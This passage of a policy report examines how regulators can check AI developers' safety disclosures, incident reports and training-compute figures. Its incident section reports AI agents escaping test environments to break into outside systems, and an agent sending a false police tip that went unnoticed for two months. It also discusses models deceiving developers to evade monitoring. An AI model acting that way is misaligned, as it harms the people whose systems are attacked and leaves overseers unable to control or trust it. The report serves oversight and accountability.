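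Part of the drop probably occurred because the researchers added new items, which made the test harder, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies also get credit on the index for disclosing information whether or not it is true, so Selby Heating would get full marks for publishing its revenue even if the figure were false.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies didn't set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, didn't name a level of capability at which they would pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks.

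AI developers don't have decades of accidents to calculate risks from, as industries such as aviation do, so a developer that leaves out a number may be honestly admitting that it doesn't know the risk. Leaving out the conditions for a pause is harder to excuse, because a company can decide those without any accident data. SB 53 requires neither the number nor the conditions, so a framework near the bottom of this ranking could comply with the law as long as it describes some approach to each of the ten subjects.

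System cards, the reports developers publish about their models, are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests. Some have also been late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, arguing that the first release was experimental. SB 53 now requires a report by the day the developer makes the model available to others, but exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could try to stretch that exemption to cover a public "preview".

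In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of them may not be late, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. A program could find missing summaries for the AI Office, since it would only have to check whether a document exists.

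### How quickly governments learn of incidents

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Several governments found out late or from someone other than the companies.

| What happened | When | Who learned of it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July | The EU, from a company blog post, according to a member of the European Parliament |
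| An OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data | June | The Australian government, not until September |
| Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders | July | The police, after Anthropic took two months to detect and report it |

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped write the AI Act, made the complaint about the blog post. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) cover the other two cases. These cases are not a random sample, because a three-month delay makes news and a prompt confidential report doesn't, but they show that delays of months happen at two of the leading developers.

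California's law probably didn't require a report of any of the three. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
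- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

If someone stole a copy of a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth kind of reportable incident, but the company whose agents were involved would decide whether they had been deceptive enough to count. Supporters of tougher rules want a lower threshold for reporting, and in September Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on covering losses of control like these, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

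In Europe, people disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. OpenAI may not have owed the serious incident report it filed (Hennis 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). If companies report more than the law requires, the number of reports will depend partly on which companies are cautious, much as the SEC's records depend on which cases it pursues.

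Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in November that AI companies do send incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings, possibly not before January.

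Virkkunen's remark about companies not knowing points to a weakness in the deadlines, which do not run from the incident itself. California's clock starts when the developer discovers an incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that one occurred, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. If an agent broke into a hospital's network on 1 July, the developer's staff noticed on 1 September, and they concluded on 3 September that it counted as a critical incident, California's clock would start on 1 September and New York's on 3 September.

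| | Clock starts | Report due | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (15 days) | 1 September | 16 September | 77 |
| New York (72 hours) | 3 September | 6 September | 67 |

New York's much stricter deadline cuts ten days from a 77-day delay. Nearly all the delay comes before either law's reporting period begins, so a developer that monitors its agents less closely has more time to report. Regulators would gain more from requiring developers to log what their agents do online and check the logs within a set period than from a shorter deadline.

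Regulators could also measure the delays. A report to California must give the date of the incident, so a program could calculate how long the report took to arrive. The report need not give the date of discovery, and without that nobody can tell whether the developer was slow to discover the incident or slow to report it. The state will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will be anonymized, so outsiders won't be able to compare companies. The summaries could still give the typical gaps between incident, discovery and report.

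The best check on missing reports is a source other than the developer. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack, just as a housing developer has its own record of what it owes Norwick. Employees are another source, as they are for corporate fraud. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and it pays no reward. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU has opened an anonymous channel for insiders, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The EU's public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

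### AI developers as securities filers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which made it subject to the same disclosure rules as Norwick, including the requirement to publish audited accounts. Its filings disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion. No safety law in the table would have required the company to disclose these commitments.

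Investors need the total because it affects whether the company can pay its bills, but it doesn't show how much of the computing will train new models rather than serve customers. No SEC form has a place for the results of safety tests.

Under securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, whether or not it matters to public safety. The false police tip cost Anthropic almost nothing, so a shareholder could sensibly ignore it. But a safety regulator would want to know that an agent contacted the police on its own and that nobody at the company noticed for weeks.

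The SEC requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule covers attacks on the company's own systems. If a company's AI agent attacks someone else, the company has to tell investors only if the consequences, such as a large lawsuit, are material to it. Alphabet and Microsoft earn most of their money outside AI, so an incident in their AI work is even less likely to be material. Private developers don't file these reports.

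Under securities law, investors who bought shares in a public offering and lost money can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's base offering raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so a misleading safety claim in those documents could cost it far more than one under SB 53. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to keep safety claims in investor documents few and vague.

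Warnings can also mislead investors when they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors user data "may" be misused when it knew this had already happened. An AI developer would run the same risk if it warned that its agents could break into other companies' systems without disclosing that they already had. A program could look for such mismatches by comparing a company's risk factors with its published incidents, though it would not have access to the confidential reports.

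David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. In its best-known earlier cases about AI, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. An investigator can check whether a firm uses AI by looking at its software, but checking whether a model is as safe as its developer claims requires people who can test it, rather than the accountants and lawyers who review filings.

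The SEC's letters to Anthropic about its share offering should become public soon and will show whether the staff asked about anything besides finances.

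## Checking reported training compute

Most of what AI developers report about safety is hard to quantify, but training compute is a count of operations. EU and state laws base their thresholds on this count. Like an accounting figure, it has a unit and is calculated with a simple sum. Outside parties also hold records that can help check it, because a developer has to buy or rent chips, house them and power them.

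### What counts as training

A regulator must decide which operations count before it can check a developer's reported training compute. Suppose Corran, an imaginary developer, kept these records for its latest model.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust the model after the main run | 2 | 9 |
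| Synthetic data, text that an older model wrote for the new one to learn from | 2 | 11 |
| An earlier run that failed | 3 | 14 |
| A larger "teacher" model whose answers the new model learned to imitate, known as distillation | 15 | 29 |

Corran could report anything from 7 to 29, in units of 10^25 operations, so its total could fall below or above the 10^26 threshold. California's law counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, for a total of 9. The AI Act's recitals also mention synthetic data, which would bring the total to 11. Neither passage mentions failed runs or distillation.

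If failed runs don't count, a developer could describe a rehearsal as a failed run, though leaving out a run that added nothing to the finished model seems fair. With distillation, it is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model. If it doesn't count, a developer can train one huge model for internal use and sell only smaller copies that stay under the threshold. If it counts in full, the same operations count again for every copy, and a developer that distilled another company's model may not know how much compute that model took. Accountants face a similar question when they decide when a sale counts, and Selby broke the rule on this.

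### One unobserved number

Once the definition is settled, the sum is

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds × utilization.

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose Corran runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

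| Utilization | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 35% | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 25% | 0.97 × 10^26 |

The run crosses the 10^26 threshold if utilization is above about 26%. Outsiders might confirm the number of chips and the dates, but only Corran's logs show the utilization.

The count of operations also depends on the format of the numbers. Chips usually work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information. He gave these figures in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If Corran used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the run at 25% utilization would come to 1.9 × 10^26 operations, although the chips would have done no more useful work.

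The calculation is still useful for ruling companies out. A company that had only 5,000 of these chips for 90 days could not have reached 10^26 operations, even at full speed in the 8-bit format.

### Records that other people hold

A regulator could match a compute report against six kinds of outside record.

| Record | Who holds it | How precise it is | Does it show what the chips did? |
|---|---|---|---|
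| Chip sales | Chipmakers and buyers | Exact in the seller's books, estimated by outsiders | No |
| Cloud bills | Cloud company and customer | Exact on chips and hours | Only whose account they ran on |
| Power use | Utility and data center operator | Exact at the meter | Only how busy the building was |
| Building permits | Local authorities | Planned size, which may change | No |
| Satellite images | Imaging companies | Good for buildings and cooling equipment, rough for chips | No |
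| Capital spending | The company, in its securities filings | Exact in total | Rarely, because companies seldom split it by use |

Chip sales are a poor guide to which developers trained which models, because many buyers rent their chips out or use them for other work. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used just 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

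Cloud bills are more useful because both the seller and the buyer record them. SpaceX rents Anthropic computing power equal to about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to Toyo Keizai's *『米国会社四季報』編集長が解説､巨額IPOのアンソロピックとスペースXの決算から見えるAI相場を動かすカネの流れ*. Both companies are now listed, so a program could compare their reports of the deal. This would expose a hidden contract, but it wouldn't show whether the buyer had hidden a training run. If those chips performed like Corran's at 25% utilization, they would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so a month's bill could cover two runs above the threshold or none.

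Power figures have the same weakness when they cover a whole company. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI told investors it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. If each of Corran's chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, its run uses 70 megawatts, only 5% of Anthropic's estimated total. Metering a single building would be more informative, because a training run probably draws steadier power than a service that customers use less at night. An operator could reduce that difference by running other work at night.

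Permits and satellite images show where someone is building computing capacity, often before the chips arrive. They help a regulator decide where to look, but they go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Securities filings give reliable totals for computing costs. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, but the filing doesn't break that sum down further. At the price SpaceX charges, about $5 per chip-hour, Corran's run would cost roughly $570 million, or 6% of Anthropic's half-year bill. Capital spending figures alone would omit much of a developer's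 computing costs, because rented chips appear as capital spending in their owner's accounts, not in those of the company renting them.

All six records would look almost the same whether Corran's utilization was 25% or 35%. They set an upper limit on how much training a developer could have done, and for a large developer that limit is far above the threshold.

### What outside estimates are worth

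Epoch AI estimates the computing power each developer uses, which differs from what it owns. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for example, doesn't count the chips that Google rents to Anthropic toward Google's own AI lab. If a developer has published enough about a model, Epoch calculates the number of training operations from the model's design, or from the chips used and the training time. Otherwise it infers the figure, partly from how well the model performs. It estimated about 5 × 10^25 operations for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and warned that the evidence was limited.

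Estimates of training compute can be far off even when a developer hints at the cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". Two reasonable readings of that remark give very different estimates.

| | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 million | $80 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $4 | $2 |
| Chip-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
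| Operations per second per chip | 10^15 (16-bit) | 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% |
| Total operations | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The high reading is 13 times the low one, and California's threshold lies between them.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong thread.

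Nesov then revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The guess used the standard approximation that training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. A token is a word or part of one, and active parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model uses for any one token.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
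| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilization | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Total operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |

Nesov changed these inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, without new measurements of any of them. If the new guess is right, the earlier one was about four times too high, even though it was internally consistent. A regulator that had compared an honest report from Anthropic with outside estimates would have flagged the report.

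Estimates based on performance assume that better models take more compute, so they will be too high for any developer that trains more efficiently than its rivals. For the same reason, regulators can't use them to detect whether compute is becoming a worse guide to ability.

Anthropic's statement is self-reported, and as Nesov points out, the word "most" leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. The company also had a reason to look efficient. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026), its pitch to investors before the November share sale relied heavily on "compute multipliers", where a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. The chart of these multipliers had no numbers on its vertical axis. Since June, however, Anthropic has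 supported a lower threshold, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. The statement is probably true, but an outsider could not have established it from the six records above.

### Reports just below the threshold

If developers understate their training compute to avoid the rules, reported figures should cluster just below 10^26 operations, and a regulator could test for this. The digit test for rounded earnings uses the same idea, but it was applied to hundreds of thousands of quarterly reports, far more than AI developers are likely to file.

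Suppose 200 models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 20 of them would fall between 0.8 and 1.25 × 10^26, ten on each side of the 10^26 threshold. If one in five of the developers just above the threshold reported a figure just below it, the split would become 12 to 8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time, so the regulator could not tell this split from chance.

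To detect that much cheating four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the regulator would need about 150 models in the narrow band, which means about 1,600 in total. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts only 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Few developers publish their training compute, so anyone but a regulator would have an even smaller sample. The test would work if nearly every developer cheated, because a split of 20 to 0 almost never happens by chance.

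Bunching just below the threshold would not prove false reporting, because a developer may legally plan a run of 0.95 × 10^26 operations to stay under it, much as a company may sell an asset in December to improve its annual results.

### Proposals for verified reporting

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, followed by model evaluations and risk assessments. A wrong figure then does less harm, because it leads only to an unnecessary check or a missed one, and the regulator can set the threshold low enough to allow for errors. Developers would still need a reason to report honestly, and the main ways to provide one are outside inspection and technical checks.

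Outsiders have begun to inspect AI developers' internal data, though not their compute reports specifically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers can't see the redacted evidence and have to trust METR, roughly as investors trust an auditor whose working papers they never see. Anthropic also plans to give embedded outside evaluators much the same access as its own risk teams, and wants them to monitor how it divides its computing power, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones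 para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, which a cloud bill could not have shown.

For a more thorough technical check, Corran could save a copy of its model every few hours, along with the data it used in between. Inspectors would pick a few of these intervals at random, repeat the training on chips they control, and see whether they got the same model. Repeating 1% of Corran's run would cost about $6 million at SpaceX's price. This would confirm the operations that Corran had recorded, but inspectors would still have to compare its records with the chip-hours on its bills to find work it had left out.

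Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for smaller ones. In October 2026, David Sacks objected that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A run of that size would cost about $60 million on Corran's assumptions, and a company that can spend that much can afford some paperwork. But the price of such a run will fall, so Sacks may well be right in the long run. Epoch AI similarly concludes from its projections of model counts that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

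Secrecy matters more to the leading developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a much weaker one to withhold a compute total from a regulator that keeps it confidential. Anthropic's disclosure in December suggests that a company can even publish a rough total without serious harm.

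The most serious objection is that the amount of training compute matters less each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, below even the EU's threshold. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10^26 operations. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold will miss capable models.

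OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tracking pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A METR employee, speaking personally, called this "much better than just compute", quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi). But loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, but scored 137 on an index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for it, but faking a low ability score would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

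A company's total yearly spending on computing for research and training may be the best figure for a regulator that wants one it can check. Auditors already check the accounts it comes from, and the records of the companies the developer rents from can confirm much of it. It also doesn't depend on how heavily the hardware is used or on which training runs are counted. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of any one run is less informative than it used to be. The figure would identify which companies to watch but not which models, and private developers would have to start reporting it.

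## Checking AI safety reports automatically

Apart from training compute, most of what AI developers report about safety is prose. Programs can already search this prose for missing items, compare versions of a document and find contradictions between documents. But there are too few large developers (about a dozen) to compare one with its peers, and too few proven violations (almost none) to score a developer by its resemblance to past offenders.

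### Methods that work now

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, so a program can check for each one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a program that does something similar for 50 AI models. It searched the web for documentation on 23 items, such as child safety tests and tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Three language models then labelled each item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decided. The whole exercise cost less than $3. By comparison, scoring 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* took from July to December, including time for the companies to respond.

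A developer's score depends heavily on which items are on the list. In the same year, xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, while the Index covers many other topics. This would be less of a problem for a regulator with a legal list of required items. Mamirov and colleagues didn't report how often their program agreed with human graders, and they acknowledge that developers could tailor their documents to get a higher score.

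*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 43 versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, following each commitment through 12 revisions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

For eight of the revisions, the developer published its own account of the changes. Readers of those accounts could not have identified 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts. The accounts left out 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous research speed-up. A later version dropped the number, while the announcement described the danger levels as "sharpened". Zhu doesn't infer any intent to hide changes, since the people who write these accounts may care most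 about what they added.

A program that compares the two texts would find such a change however the developer described it. The program needs its own archive, because developers replaced nine files without a new version label, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because the code of practice requires companies to send it each update within five business days. California requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change, but a justification can explain the new policy at length without listing what was removed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

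Third, a program can already look for contradictions, because a developer reports to several places. It may describe one incident to California, New York and the AI Office, and mention it again in a system card. If the regulators shared their reports, a program could compare the dates, the systems affected and the stated cause. This check cannot detect an incident that the developer leaves out of every document.

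### Too few developers for the rest

A program flagged Norwick's slow-paying customers because other pump makers' customers paid faster. That comparison needs a fairly large group of similar companies. With a dozen AI developers, one unusual company shifts the average the others are compared with. Developers also choose their own tests. If one reports that its model completed 40% of hacking tasks and another reports 70%, the second model may be more dangerous or its tasks may have been easier.

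Incident counts are also hard to compare. A developer that reports 20 incidents may have careless engineers, or it may monitor its agents more closely than a rival that reports two. At present, peer comparison can at most show that Corran, the imaginary developer from the compute example, omits a subject that most other developers cover.

Scores learned from past cases are harder to apply to AI developers. Dechow and colleagues fitted the F-score to 494 misstated company-years, and it still produced dozens of false flags for each true one. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time for cases to accumulate. The most prominent case against a developer is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its claims are still allegations, so the case can't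 yet be used as a confirmed example to train a score.

Suppose that one of 12 developers had a proven violation and a program looked for characteristics that set that developer apart. If the program tried 30 irrelevant characteristics, such as having an office in Dublin, and each belonged to just one developer at random, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them belonged to the offender. The program would then wrongly treat that characteristic as a sign of violations.

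### A promised test that is missing

The workable methods can be combined, for example, to compare Corran's safety framework with the system card for its new model. A language model lists every test that Corran promises in the framework to run before a release, then searches the card for each one and quotes any passage it finds.

| Promise in the framework | What the system card contains | Result |
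|---|---|---|
| Test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons | Results of two tests | Match |
| Test whether it can break into computer networks | Results of one test | Match |
| Have an outside organisation repeat the network test | The organisation's name and conclusion | Match |
| Test whether it can copy itself to outside computers | Nothing | Flag |

Corran may have skipped the test, or run it and disliked the result. But there are several innocent explanations:

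- The card reports the test under another name, such as "autonomy". Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model.
- The framework requires the test only when a model is much more capable than the last one, and this model isn't.
- Corran dropped the promise in a revision before the release, or moved it to a companion document.
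- An almost identical earlier model passed the test, and Corran relied on that result.
- Corran ran the test but kept the result confidential for security reasons.

Staff could check the first three explanations themselves with the full documents and an archive of old versions. For the others, they would have to ask Corran whether it ran the test, on which version of the model and on what date, and ask to see the record. If Corran didn't run it, they would ask who decided that, when, and why. The dates matter because Corran could run the test after the letter arrives and send a genuine result. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined, so the answer could have legal consequences.

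The small number of AI developers keeps the number of flags manageable. Suppose 12 developers each release six models a year and promise 20 tests for each, which makes 1,440 promises to check. If 2% of the tests are missing, and the program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the tests that aren't missing, it produces 97 flags a year, of which 26 are correct. With a precision of 27%, a flag is far from enough for an accusation, but sending a letter about each one would mean only about two letters a week.

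The program wouldn't detect a bad test. Corran could ask its model to copy itself once, with a badly written prompt, and truthfully report that the model failed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, would make this harder. Developers following it would state, for example, how many people graded the answers, their qualifications, and whether anyone checked an automated grader against human ones. If regulators required these details, a program could check that they were included, and an expert could read them.

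### How well language models grade the documents

The checks above depend on a language model reading a document roughly as a competent person would. Researchers often measure how closely the model's readings match people's with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff set 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

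Zhu used a Claude model for the first pass over 710 commitments and then personally settled the doubtful cases. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50. Their agreement with the final codes (alpha) was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all. The models were therefore reliable at finding changes but less reliable at judging how well the developer had described them. Because Zhu was the only person who coded the documents, the figures show that the models can follow Zhu's instructions consistently, but not that a panel of lawyers would agree with them. Every model was a version of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic also wrote some of the frameworks, so a regulator should use models from more than one company.

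Language models agree less with human graders on broader questions. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had language models score how closely AI safety documents matched each other on a list of activities. On a five-point scale, their scores differed from the human scores by an average of between one and two points, even though the human graders mostly agreed with each other. The paper's explanation is that the models probably lacked worked examples and detailed scoring instructions, which a regulator could supply.

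*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as compliance checkers, had trained legal experts rate how likely excerpts of technical documentation were to comply with the EU AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just under the minimum Krippendorff recommends. If experts can't agree on whether a paragraph complies, a program's verdict on it isn't good evidence of compliance either, even if the program often matches their average rating.

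Language models do better at grading test answers. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), they agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The models were scoring other AI models' answers against written criteria, which is easier than judging a policy document. The pipeline also runs its own tests on a model to produce evidence under the EU's code of practice. This suggests another approach for regulators, who would depend less on developers' reports if they could run tests themselves. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled answers, which could be a problem if graders refuse the most dangerous ones.

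Regulators should therefore ask language models narrow questions, such as whether a framework promises a particular test, and have people judge whether the framework is adequate. Another reason to divide the work this way is that the models do poorly on text that misleads by omission.

### What safety reports lack

| | Financial filings | AI safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in arithmetic | Assets must equal liabilities plus equity | None, apart from training compute |
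| Format | Standard codes for most figures | Web pages and PDFs, with section names that vary by developer |
| Outside audit | Required every year for the accounts | Not required by California; required by Illinois from 2027 |
| Price signal | Share prices, analysts' forecasts and short sellers | None for private developers; for listed ones, prices mostly follow profit |
| Comparability | A dollar of revenue means much the same at every company | Each developer chooses its own tests |
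| Known violations | Hundreds of enforcement releases | Almost none |

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers publish their documentation in a machine-readable format as well as in prose, with fixed fields for the model's version, tests and known limits. A dozen developers could adopt one far more easily than thousands of listed companies adopted XBRL. Programs would then not have to guess that "autonomy" means the copying test.

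Audits will take longer. In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems, and auditors must register with the state from 2029. The laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. A separate law does require companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

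Comparable test results are harder to get. If every developer had to run the same published test, each could train its models on the questions, and the scores would rise without the models becoming any safer. The regulator would have to keep the questions secret and keep replacing them, which takes expert staff.

### Carmakers' early-warning reports

US carmakers have reported safety data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for about two decades, under a law passed in 2000. They send quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage, a record of every death or injury claim, and field reports in which employees and technicians describe particular faults. The agency's defects office ran four statistical tests on the figures to find worrying trends and outliers, and used a text filter to decide which field reports staff should read.

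In 2014 General Motors began recalling 8.7 million vehicles because their ignition switches could slip out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags. By June 2015 the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been receiving data on the defect since 2003. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, explains why the agency's screening of that data hadn't helped.

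Much of the trouble was in the data. Carmakers had to sort faults into 24 codes, although a typical car has more than 15,000 parts. GM filed descriptions of the switch problem under engine, electrical and steering codes, so no single count rose much. Agency staff told the auditors that some carmakers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". Companies use the same trick when they replace words that investors' programs search for.

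The agency also didn't check whether the reports were complete. It had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records, and relied on what its director called the "honor system". One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Staff knew that it reported less than similar companies, and two employees phoned it to ask about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company confessed in October 2014.

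In 2012 GM moved most of its documents to the .docx format, which the agency's text filter couldn't read. Staff noticed only after the recall, and in the meantime they read just one of 13 air-bag reports that may have been related to the ignition switch. The agency had also never worked out what the scores from its statistical tests would look like if no car had a defect, so it couldn't distinguish a real problem from random variation. One test gave different results each time staff ran it on the same data, and managers didn't consider this a problem.

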